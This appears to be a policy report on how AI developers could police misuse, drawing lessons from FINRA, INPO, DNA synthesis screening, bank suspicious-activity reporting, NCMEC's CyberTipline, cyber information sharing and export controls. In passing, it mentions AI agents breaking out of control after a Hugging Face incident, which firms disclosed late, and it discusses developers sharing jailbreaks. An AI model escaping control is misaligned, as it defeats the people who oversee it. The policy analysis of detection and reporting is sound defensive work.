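FINRA's most useful feature for AI may be that it can see activity across companies. It monitors trading on 35 exchanges, an average of 884.9 billion market events a day, and looks for manipulation that no single firm could detect. AI developers have no equivalent, so probably none of them could see all the work done from the attacker's server that Google found. But conversations with a model would be harder to share than trades, which come in a standard form, because conversations are long, varied and often private. A shared AI body would probably have to pool alerts about accounts and leave the conversations with the developers.

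FINRA's sanctions would be harder to copy. It has 3,200 members and can expel one without much effect on the market or its own income. Suppose the six members of the Frontier Model Forum paid equally for an AI body. If it expelled one, it would lose a sixth of its budget and, if membership were compulsory, every hospital and business using that leading developer's products would lose them. Members would know that expulsion was unlikely. The Securities Exchange Act also lets an association limit a member's activities, which seems a better fit. For example, an AI body could bar a developer from offering exploit development until it fixed a faulty filter.

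### INPO and the nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has far less formal power than FINRA. US utilities founded it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, though no law required them to. A presidential commission investigated the accident, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* uses a classification by the scholar Joseph Rees to group most of its recommendations under four themes: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience, and professionalism. INPO inspects these aspects of how people run a plant.

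INPO's inspectors largely come from the industry. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says it has 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from its members. When a peer review finds that a plant falls short, INPO documents the gap and its causes and works with the plant to close it. Between reviews, it collects the same performance data from every station and assigns each station to one of four levels of monitoring. Just under 70% of stations are at the lightest level, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. It also reports on events at individual plants so that others can avoid similar ones.

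INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants from the public, which probably makes operators more candid. Members can still compare their own performance with the rest of the industry's on its digital platform, so poor performers face pressure from their peers. But outsiders have to rely on INPO's own account of how well the system works, and INPO answers to a board of utility chief executives. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an advisory council of 9 to 15 people from outside INPO's membership, which comments on its aims and methods but only gives advice.

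Utilities pay for INPO, and insurance gives them a reason to stay in it. The federal Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators share the cost of compensating victims of a major accident at any of their plants. Jack Devanney, a blogger and scathing critic of the federal regulator, writes that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. That would make membership effectively mandatory, but a blog is weak evidence for such an important claim.

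The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses every commercial reactor. Place describes INPO's relationship with it as "independent but somewhat collaborative". INPO looks at matters the NRC seldom examines, such as how well a utility's head office performs, and tries to raise standards above the legal minimum.

INPO and the NRC formally share one task. Federal rules require training programmes for plant staff, and INPO runs the process that accredits them. Each accreditation comes up for renewal every six years. Five people decide whether to renew it, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks each year that the process still meets the intent of its rule. An AI body could accredit developers' systems for vetting users in much the same way, with a majority of the decision-makers from outside the industry and a government agency checking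 the process.

INPO's record looks good, but it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, attributes two decades of improvement to the utilities' safety culture, a strong NRC, INPO and a change in the NRC's approach to risk. All of these operated at once. Place says that the industry has beaten its targets for reducing serious events every year since 2020, though this is INPO's measure of its own programme. There have also been bad misses. In 2002, after two decades of peer reviews and federal inspections, a workman at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a large rust hole in the top of the reactor vessel. A former NRC commissioner called it the closest brush with disaster since Three Mile Island.

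### Are AI developers hostages of each other?

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation, and explains it mainly by the utilities' dependence on each other's safety. The public does not distinguish carefully between reactors, so an accident at the worst-run plant could close the best-run one. Each utility therefore has a selfish reason to pay for inspections of other utilities' plants and to put up with inspections of its own. Place still warns newcomers that a significant event at any plant creates difficulties for the whole industry.

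AI developers are in this position to some extent. If an attacker used one company's model to help cause mass deaths, legislators would probably not limit their response to that company. The developers' agreement to exchange jailbreaks suggests they see some common interest.

But AI companies can also gain from each other's failures. While export controls kept Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic's customers could turn to a rival, whereas a household cannot switch to a safer reactor. INPO also finds cooperation harder where firms compete. Companies that design new reactors want to protect their intellectual property, and INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them.

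Blame is also easier to assign in the nuclear industry than in AI. A reactor accident happens at a known plant with a known operator. An attacker can use several AI models, including an open-weight model on a private computer, and investigators may never establish which of them mattered. A developer that expects to escape blame has less reason to be careful, and its competitors have less reason to inspect it.

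Industry self-policing can also extend to firms abroad. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators founded a world association similar to INPO, and INPO's staff visit a Chinese reactor several times a year. An American group of AI developers without that reach could enforce excellent standards and still suffer from an attack using a non-member's model.

Governments could give AI developers more financial reason to care about each other's safeguards by making them share the cost of compensating victims of a major AI-enabled attack, as nuclear operators do after an accident. One objection is that careful companies would pay for careless ones. Nuclear operators accept this partly because they can inspect each other, so an AI scheme would need to give developers, or a body acting for them, a similar right.

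### DNA makers and their consortium

Companies that make DNA to order founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members agree to compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and to check who the customer is. An AI developer does much the same when it combines a classifier with trusted access. Members pay for their own screening. The consortium can set a standard for them, but it can't fine them and has no authority over companies that don't join.

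The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That would be impressive coverage for a voluntary scheme against accidents, which could happen at any supplier, but a malicious buyer can look for a supplier among the remaining 20%.

The US government tried to close this gap through its spending. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Such a rule also covers only customers who depend on federal money, and someone planning an attack probably doesn't. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening.

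The DNA industry's best lesson for AI is how to respond when screening has a weakness. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of known harmful proteins that screening software might miss. Before publishing, they privately warned suppliers and makers of screening software and worked with them on a fix, which made detection much better but still imperfect. The researchers made none of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how dangerous the designs are.

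The team also kept the sensitive data out of the published paper. IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, holds the data and decides who may see it, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous parts. AI developers could follow the same steps for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models: a private warning, a joint repair, and then publication without the riskiest details. If an outside body held those details, a developer would not have to decide which of its critics may see evidence of its weaknesses. But the method depends on suppliers taking part. A company outside the network might not hear of a weakness until it was public, and a voluntary scheme could not make it install the repair.

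### When self-policing works

These three industries suggest three conditions that help, although three cases cannot prove a general rule.

| Condition | Brokers | Nuclear operators | DNA makers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts the others | To some extent | Strongly | To some extent | To some extent |
| Firms have to join | Yes, by law | Probably, because of insurance | No | No |
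| A regulator can step in | SEC | NRC | In the US, mainly through research funding | Case by case, for example through export controls |

The conditions can partly replace one another. An investor who distrusts one broker can move to another, so brokers depend much less on each other's reputations than nuclear operators do. Compulsory membership makes up for that. INPO did not need a legal duty to join because its members already had strong reasons to. AI developers, like brokers, have the weaker form of shared reputation, which suggests that their body would need compulsory membership more than INPO did. It would also need a regulator able to judge whether it was doing its work, and CAISI has neither the SEC's powers nor its resources.

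Stanford's fraud is the strongest evidence that even compulsory membership backed by government oversight would not be enough. His firm had to belong to FINRA's predecessor, which the SEC oversaw and had sent a detailed warning about the scheme. The fraud continued for more than three years after that letter. Local staff were unsure of their authority, nobody had told them when to involve their superiors, and other warnings were kept in separate files. An AI body would need to decide in advance which warnings must go to senior staff, how quickly, and who may act while its authority over a case is in doubt.

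## What can be learned from firms that report threats to the state?

A developer's warning about a dangerous user helps only if someone with the power to act reads it. Banks, online platforms and cybersecurity companies have passed on such warnings for years. In all three fields a private firm usually sees the suspicious activity first, but the duties US law places on firms are quite different in each.

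| | Banks | Online platforms | Network defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they look for? | Payments that suggest a crime | Sexual abuse images, grooming and trafficking of children | Attack methods, hostile servers, software flaws |
| Must they look? | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Must they report? | Yes | Yes, once they know | Mostly no |
| Who hears first? | A Treasury bureau | A non-profit clearinghouse | Other firms and government agencies |

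### Bank reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require banks and many other financial businesses to watch for crime among their customers. A bank first checks who a new customer is, including who owns a company that opens an account, and estimates how risky they are. Its software then flags unusual payments for employees to investigate. If the bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) containing names, account details and a written explanation.

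Banks usually have to report a suspicious transaction if it involves $5,000 or more, according to GAO. They generally have 30 days to file after detecting the facts behind the report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect, and they should also telephone the authorities about urgent cases. They are not allowed to tell the customer about the report, and federal law protects them if the customer finds out and sues.

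The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects such reports as the US financial intelligence unit. FinCEN puts them in a database that 464 agencies can search, so a report may sit unread until a detective looks up a name. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) for the year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Businesses also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which require no suspicion.

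Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts only 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year. The lower figure may leave out repeat reports on the same activity, since Thomson Reuters estimates that continuing and amended filings add about 20% to the official count.

### How many bank reports are useful?

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members about their anti-money-laundering work in 2017. Its report, *Getting to Effectiveness*, found that they employed more than 14,000 people on this work, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19 banks, roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

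The institute wants lighter rules, and it chose a narrow measure. An investigator who finds everything she needs in the report has no reason to contact the bank. FinCEN's figures start from investigations instead of reports, and they look much better:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Tax agency (IRS) criminal investigations opened in 2025 whose main subject appeared in a report | 88.6% |
| IRS criminal investigations opened in 2025 that began with a report | 11.7% |
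| Active FBI investigations of complex financial crime linked to reports | 38.8% |
| Active FBI investigations of international terrorism linked to reports | 15.1% |

These percentages cover cash reports as well as SARs. The difference between the two IRS figures matters most for AI. Bank reports usually help investigators who already have a suspect, and much less often give them a new one. This help is valuable in a fraud case, where police can trace the money afterwards. But a warning that someone is using a model to plan an attack on a hospital must be read before the attack, so an archive that police search by name would not be enough.

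Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that the system doesn't work. He estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025, based on the average for earlier years, and that only about 275 of them began with a report. If his total is right, FinCEN's percentages imply that about 308 began with a report, including 275 that began with a SAR. Either number is tiny beside 4.8 million SARs, but both leave out investigations by the FBI and every other agency that uses the database. Anthony's argument about FinCEN's user survey is better supported. About 90% of some 1,400 respondents found the data helpful, but FinCEN itself warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

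Better evidence is scarce because investigators rarely record whether a report helped them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which of their reports were useful. Congress had already required the Justice Department to supply yearly statistics on the reports' use, but GAO concluded that the statistics needed improvement. Access to cash reports, at least, has been counted. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

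### Why banks report too much

Banks have good reason to file reports they think are probably useless, a habit known as defensive over-reporting. They may be fined for failing to file a necessary report, whereas an unnecessary one takes some staff time.

Suppose a bank spends 21 hours on a suspicious activity report, at $100 an hour, and the penalty for a missed report is $1 million. Filing costs $2,100, so it pays whenever the chance of a penalty is above 0.21%. The bank would then file even if it were 99.7% sure that it would not be penalized for not filing. The hourly cost and the penalty are invented, but the 21 hours come from a survey of banks reported in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. FinCEN's estimate is about two hours, which would make over-reporting even cheaper. The bank's calculation also leaves out the police time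 that a useless report wastes and the harm to an innocent customer, who cannot sue.

FinCEN does impose fines, with more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025 on TD Bank, a casino and a subsidiary of the security company Brink's. The head of the Bank Policy Institute complains that government examiners push banks to investigate irrelevant matters. The quality of reports also suffers. A lawyer writing for the legal website Mondaq describes reports on conduct that was unusual but lawful, often without the facts investigators needed.

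A higher threshold would help somewhat. GAO cites a FinCEN analysis estimating that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% and cash reports by 65% in 2018. AI misuse has no dollar amount, so its reporting threshold would have to depend on the strength of the evidence and how much harm the user could do. Both are matters of judgement, and a developer that feared punishment would lower its threshold, as banks have.

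### Police and banks on the same case

The United Kingdom has suspicious activity reports too, and since 2015 the National Crime Agency has also run the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce with major banks. Investigators bring a live case to vetted bank staff, who search their banks' records and share what they find through the agency. Investigators learn about accounts they didn't know existed, and the banks learn what the police consider important.

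Ordinary reporting lacks both of those things. Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations* summarises a critical study of reporting systems in several countries by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. The study looked at such partnerships as a way to disrupt crime. The taskforce should produce more leads per case than routine reports do, but partly because the police choose which cases to bring.

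The United States has a larger and less personal version, in which investigators ask financial institutions through FinCEN whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per subject. Banks may also share suspicions with each other, but permission doesn't guarantee that they will. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, yet only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing.

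AI developers could answer similar requests. If the police seized the attack server that Google's analysts found, they could ask each developer which accounts had connected to it. But such requests work only when the police already have a lead. The Canadian police could not have asked OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge account, because they didn't know it existed. An AI scheme would therefore also need developers to send some warnings unprompted.

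### Child abuse images

US platforms report child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit partly funded by the government, has run it since 1998. US law requires platforms to report abuse material, grooming and child sex trafficking when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to search for it.

Many large platforms search anyway, using software that converts each image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Some hashes still match after a user resizes or compresses the image. NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which took part voluntarily.

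When a report arrives, NCMEC tries to work out where the offence happened and refers the report to the police there. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million files, and 77% of the reports concerned users outside the United States. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

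The total number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse takes place. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle reports about the same viral content, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. Changes in the law can also raise or lower it. The REPORT Act of 2024 made reporting of grooming and trafficking compulsory, and trafficking reports rose by 323% in 2025. In the European Union, platforms lost their legal permission to scan voluntarily on 3 April 2026. During an earlier lapse in that permission, reports from the EU fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

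The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the CyberTipline in 2024 and found that police struggled to tell which reports to pursue first. Two reports can look similar even when one would lead to a person who is abusing a child and the other to someone who reposted an old image in outrage. Many platforms also leave out details that would help investigators choose. The Verge's *Tip line that guards against child sexual abuse images may struggle* reports the researchers' conclusion that NCMEC needs better technology, especially as AI-generated images arrive.

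NCMEC's own 2025 figures point to the same weakness. More than 10% of companies' reports lacked enough information to establish where the offence occurred. NCMEC named 12 companies where more than half of the reports had this problem. The 12 included xAI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and Amazon's AI services.

Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in AI training data, and none contained usable information about an offender or a victim. These made up almost three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI. Of the rest, more than 182,000 concerned offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, generated it or tried to. The total alone would therefore have given a very misleading picture of how many people were misusing AI.

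### Why a known image is easier than a new request

A fingerprint match relies on a decision human analysts have already made about the same picture. The platform also needs to know very little about the user, because almost no one can legally possess the image. A reviewer who doubts the match can look at the picture.

The hospital's security researcher is a much harder case because an attacker could send the same request. The developer would have to judge her purpose, which can't be found in a list of past requests.

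NCMEC has a similar difficulty with grooming, where a platform has to interpret a conversation. Of 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, a little over 800 involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. The others could still be very serious, since the category includes blackmail with sexual images. Police therefore can't tell how quickly to act from a label as broad as "enticement", and the same would be true of "cyber misuse".

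Fingerprints could still help catch some misuse of AI. Developers could exchange hashes of known malicious files or the text of known jailbreaks, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already share collections of jailbreaks. But an attacker can reword a jailbreak, so exact matching would mainly catch people who copy one from the internet. Those people may include many amateurs but probably not a state's hackers.

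### Cyber threats

Companies that defend networks mostly share warnings voluntarily. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a hub for one sector, such as water, finance or health care. If a hospital finds the address of a server that attacked it, its ISAC can pass the address to other hospitals, which can block it the same day. The hospitals benefit without waiting for an arrest, whereas a bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) may never learn what came of it.

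Lawyers can still make firms hesitate to share data, since doing so might expose them to claims over privacy or surveillance. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk by giving companies privacy and liability protections when they share information about threats and vulnerabilities with government and each other (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

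Congress has not secured this protection for the long term. The Act reached the end of its original ten-year term in September 2025 and lapsed twice before a stopgap law extended it to 11 December 2026. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

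The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse created under Executive Order 14409 also depends on the Act. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The clearinghouse removes duplicate reports so that engineers don't waste time on the same software flaw. Industry associations told House leaders that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. Even with the Act in force, Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how an arrangement would handle liability and confidentiality before they join it.

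Legal protection has not been enough to keep firms sharing threat information. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the Act's protections were in force. That system is only one channel, and firms may have moved to others. But several experts in GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge.

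AI companies have been slow to report their own failures too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further cases of AI agents breaking out, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the president's advisers discussed national standards for reporting such incidents and ways for infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

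A duty to report is hard to put into practice even after Congress passes it. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rules needed to bring it into force had still not taken effect in early 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Industry groups had objected that the draft rules covered too much.

### The missing AI centre

In July 2025 the US AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would be the first such centre for a technology rather than a sector. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies share information about threats and brief the government, so that agencies could quickly warn businesses about new kinds of attack.

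The AI-ISAC made little visible progress. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was still circulating and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were worried about duplicating the work of private groups, presumably including the Frontier Model Forum. The center does not appear to have opened since.

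Other government projects have taken over parts of the planned AI-ISAC's field. Gold Eagle handles software flaws. In July the cybersecurity agency created ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils in which government and infrastructure operators coordinate and advise (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Neither appears to be responsible for receiving a developer's warning about a suspicious customer. Even an AI-ISAC might not have accepted a warning about biology, since the plan described its subject as AI-security threats.

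An existing centre can also lose support. In a 2026 letter published by Senate Democrats, the writer complained that the administration was undercutting the ISAC for state and local governments just as frontier AI made early warnings more important. An AI centre that depended on one department's budget could face the same problem.

### Choices for an AI reporting scheme

If a law required AI developers to report the misuse they find but not to look for it, a developer could avoid the duty, even unintentionally, by monitoring less. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, automated flags go to the customer, so a duty that depends on the developer knowing about misuse might never apply. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the customer must report instead. They could also require a minimum level of monitoring, but a court might then treat the developer as an agent of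 the state.

An entirely voluntary scheme would let developers decide whether to report a threat, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. A narrow duty to report seems better. Developers would have to report a user when their human reviewers conclude that the person is probably preparing a killing, a weapon of mass casualties or an attack on essential services, and could choose whether to report less serious cases. A duty to report every classifier alert would produce so many false alarms that the serious cases would be hard to find.

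Whoever receives the reports should judge them by their content. NCMEC separates reports that police can act on from those it calls informational, and an AI clearinghouse could do the same. It could ask firms for the parts of the conversation that worried their reviewers, the model's answers, the user's apparent identity and location, and what the reviewers are still unsure about.

Urgent cases need their own route, since the 30 days a bank has to file a report would be too slow for an automated cyberattack. FinCEN has a fast channel for stolen money, and its foreign partners used it to freeze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million that victims reported in fiscal year 2025. Each of those reports is a request for one specific action on particular transfers. An AI developer could expect a similarly quick response if it can name a target and an account, but not if it can only describe a user's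 unusual interest in toxins.

Firms also need to know what came of their reports. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon's AI services, xAI and Grindr in early 2026, though the criticism may not have caused them. Most banks get no comparable feedback. Police could return a code for each AI report, such as "already known", "no action" or "new investigation", without revealing details of a live case. OpenAI could then learn whether its new threshold for referrals is too low or still too high. Filling in the codes takes police time, which may be why investigators have rarely kept such records for bank reports.

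Protection from lawsuits should cover a developer that reports a user in good faith, but it need not excuse one that ignores obvious warnings. A regulator could avoid the over-reporting seen at banks by punishing persistently poor monitoring and tolerating the occasional missed account. Immunity can also harm people who are wrongly reported. If the hospital's researcher were reported by mistake and secrecy rules kept her from finding out, she couldn't correct the mistake or sue. Limiting immunity to reports that a person has reviewed would give her some protection, as would an independent office that could check the file on her behalf. Developers would need legal protection that doesn't expire every few months.

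## What can export controls do, and where do they fail?

Export controls require a company to get the government's permission before it sends a controlled item, or the knowledge behind it, to certain foreign countries or people. They apply earlier than a developer's report of a dangerous user, which can come only after that person has started using the model. The United States has applied these controls to encryption, hacking tools and AI chips, and in June 2026 to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

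### How a company comes to need a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports of technology, mainly through the Commerce Department. Through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences for them and has sole responsibility for investigating violations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

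Each entry on the list has a code. In 2025, BIS created the code 4E091 for the weights, or trained parameters, of AI models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which in export law means information needed to develop, make or use something. An exporter finds the code for its product and checks whether it needs a licence to export to the destination. If it does, it looks for an exception, and if none fits, it applies to BIS for a licence and waits for a decision.

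Some items that are not on the list still need a licence because of who is buying them or how they will be used. One rule covers military-intelligence uses and users in countries including China and Russia. BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for specified exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. Anthropic received one in June, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

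Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.13*. If the hospital's security researcher is an Indian citizen working in Boston on a temporary visa, a colleague who shows controlled source code to her has exported it to India. The rule would no longer apply to her if she became a permanent resident, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, and research that scientists ordinarily publish.

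| Source of the requirement | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | The item's technical features | An advanced AI chip |
| End-use rule | What the item will do | Chips for a foreign data centre that rents computing power to Chinese companies |
| End-user rule | Who will receive the item | A foreign military intelligence service |
| "Is informed" letter | A notice from BIS to one company | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
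| Deemed export | A foreign national's access inside the country | Controlled source code shown to an engineer on a visa |

### Companies do most of the screening

BIS writes the rules and decides on licences, but exporters have to find out who their customers are. A rule on AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this duty to the customers of foreign data centres. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, so they rented time on chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips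 would exceed that amount.

Because a chip seller might prefer not to know about a forbidden use, BIS expects it under the rule to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns each one, and to be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the seller must keep records of these checks.

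A similar rule for AI could presume that a developer knew about misuse when it supplied a reseller that refused to identify its users. That would be a heavy burden for a small developer, but monitoring less would no longer let developers avoid a duty to report misuse.

Export control is a crude way to find dangerous people, though, because it sorts customers mainly by country. The chip rule covers a Chinese company doing harmless research, although BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, if the exporter reports them. The rule doesn't cover a criminal gang in Ohio or any data centre inside the United States. Export control is therefore much better suited to keeping a capability from a hostile state than to stopping a fraudster or a lone attacker.

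### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption was the first major test of export control on software. US officials worried that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. The State Department treated encryption programs as munitions.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the source code, instructions in plain English and an academic paper about the method. It dropped the licence requirement for the paper only after he sued.

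Bernstein wrote the encryption program Snuffle partly to protest export rules that covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which produce codes that nobody can easily reverse. He thought this distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function that was already public, as he did with Snuffle. Controlling one program achieves little if people can assemble the same thing from uncontrolled parts.

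President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, but encryption remained under tighter rules than other software. Most programs escaped control if someone had published them or if foreign suppliers already offered them, but encryption programs did not get these exemptions. An American company could therefore need a licence to sell a customer abroad something the customer could get from a local firm. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads. A printed book of the same code needed no licence, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

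In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges found the licensing scheme unconstitutional. They reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as economists use graphs. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, which means the government stops speech before it happens. American courts permit this only in very rare circumstances. The government argued that code is different because it can make a computer do something, but the majority held that code was still protected. The dissenting judge accepted that source code can be expressive but thought that people did not use it that way often enough.

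The licensing procedure also counted against the government. The only test for refusing a licence was whether the export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and the regulations ruled out judicial review. A scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt judicial review would have been easier to defend.

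The ruling's authority is limited. The judges expressly declined to decide on object code, and the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules anyway. Companies could export most retail encryption products after a technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

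Export controls on encryption were also hard to sustain as policy because encryption had many lawful uses and foreign suppliers. Frontier models have many lawful uses too, but few organisations can train one, and the weights are a huge set of numbers that nobody reads as text. A government could probably keep closed weights from spreading more easily than it could a four-page program, and a developer would find it harder to argue that the weights are speech.

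### How a control on hacking tools caught the defenders

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list. Such software gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine works. The control targeted the tools that create, deliver or direct intrusion software and the technology for developing it.

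The United States normally puts Wassenaar decisions into its own rules within a few months, according to the law firm Steptoe, but this time it took eight years. BIS published a proposal in 2015 and asked industry for comments. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes more than 300 replies, in which companies, universities and others argued that the rule was too broad and would inadvertently hamper legitimate security work.

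Suppose the hospital's researcher finds a flaw in a program whose maker is in Germany. To get it fixed, she has to explain how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation may contain the information the rule was meant to control. If she waits for a licence, the hospital stays exposed. Under the deemed-export rule, even talking to a foreign colleague in the next office could have raised the same problem.

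BIS dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the control. The members agreed on changes in 2017, and BIS put them into a US rule in October 2021. According to Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, the main changes exclude technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and software that only provides basic updates. They also describe the controlled tools more narrowly, using the term "command and control".

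BIS also created a licence exception for defenders, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Its stated aim was to "avoid impeding legitimate cybersecurity research and incident response activities" (quoted by Wilson Sonsini). ACE lets companies send many controlled cybersecurity items abroad without applying for a licence, subject to conditions on who receives them and why. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each export that only a narrow set of transactions can use it. In May 2022, BIS revised the conditions for some government customers in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, according to Arnold & Porter (2022).

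Unlike trusted access programmes, the exclusion for disclosure lets the researcher send her report to Germany at once, without prior approval. Anthropic and OpenAI check applicants individually, which catches more impostors but leaves out some honest people who lack the right documents. An AI rule could combine the two methods, with a general permission for reporting and fixing flaws and individual vetting for anyone who wants working exploits.

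It is less clear how much the control hinders attackers. BIS expected the 2021 rule to have little effect on the companies it covered. That was good for defenders, but if exporters hardly change what they do, the rule may not have much effect on their worst customers either. It also doesn't stop criminals who write their own tools, because they don't apply for licences.

### Model weights on and off the list

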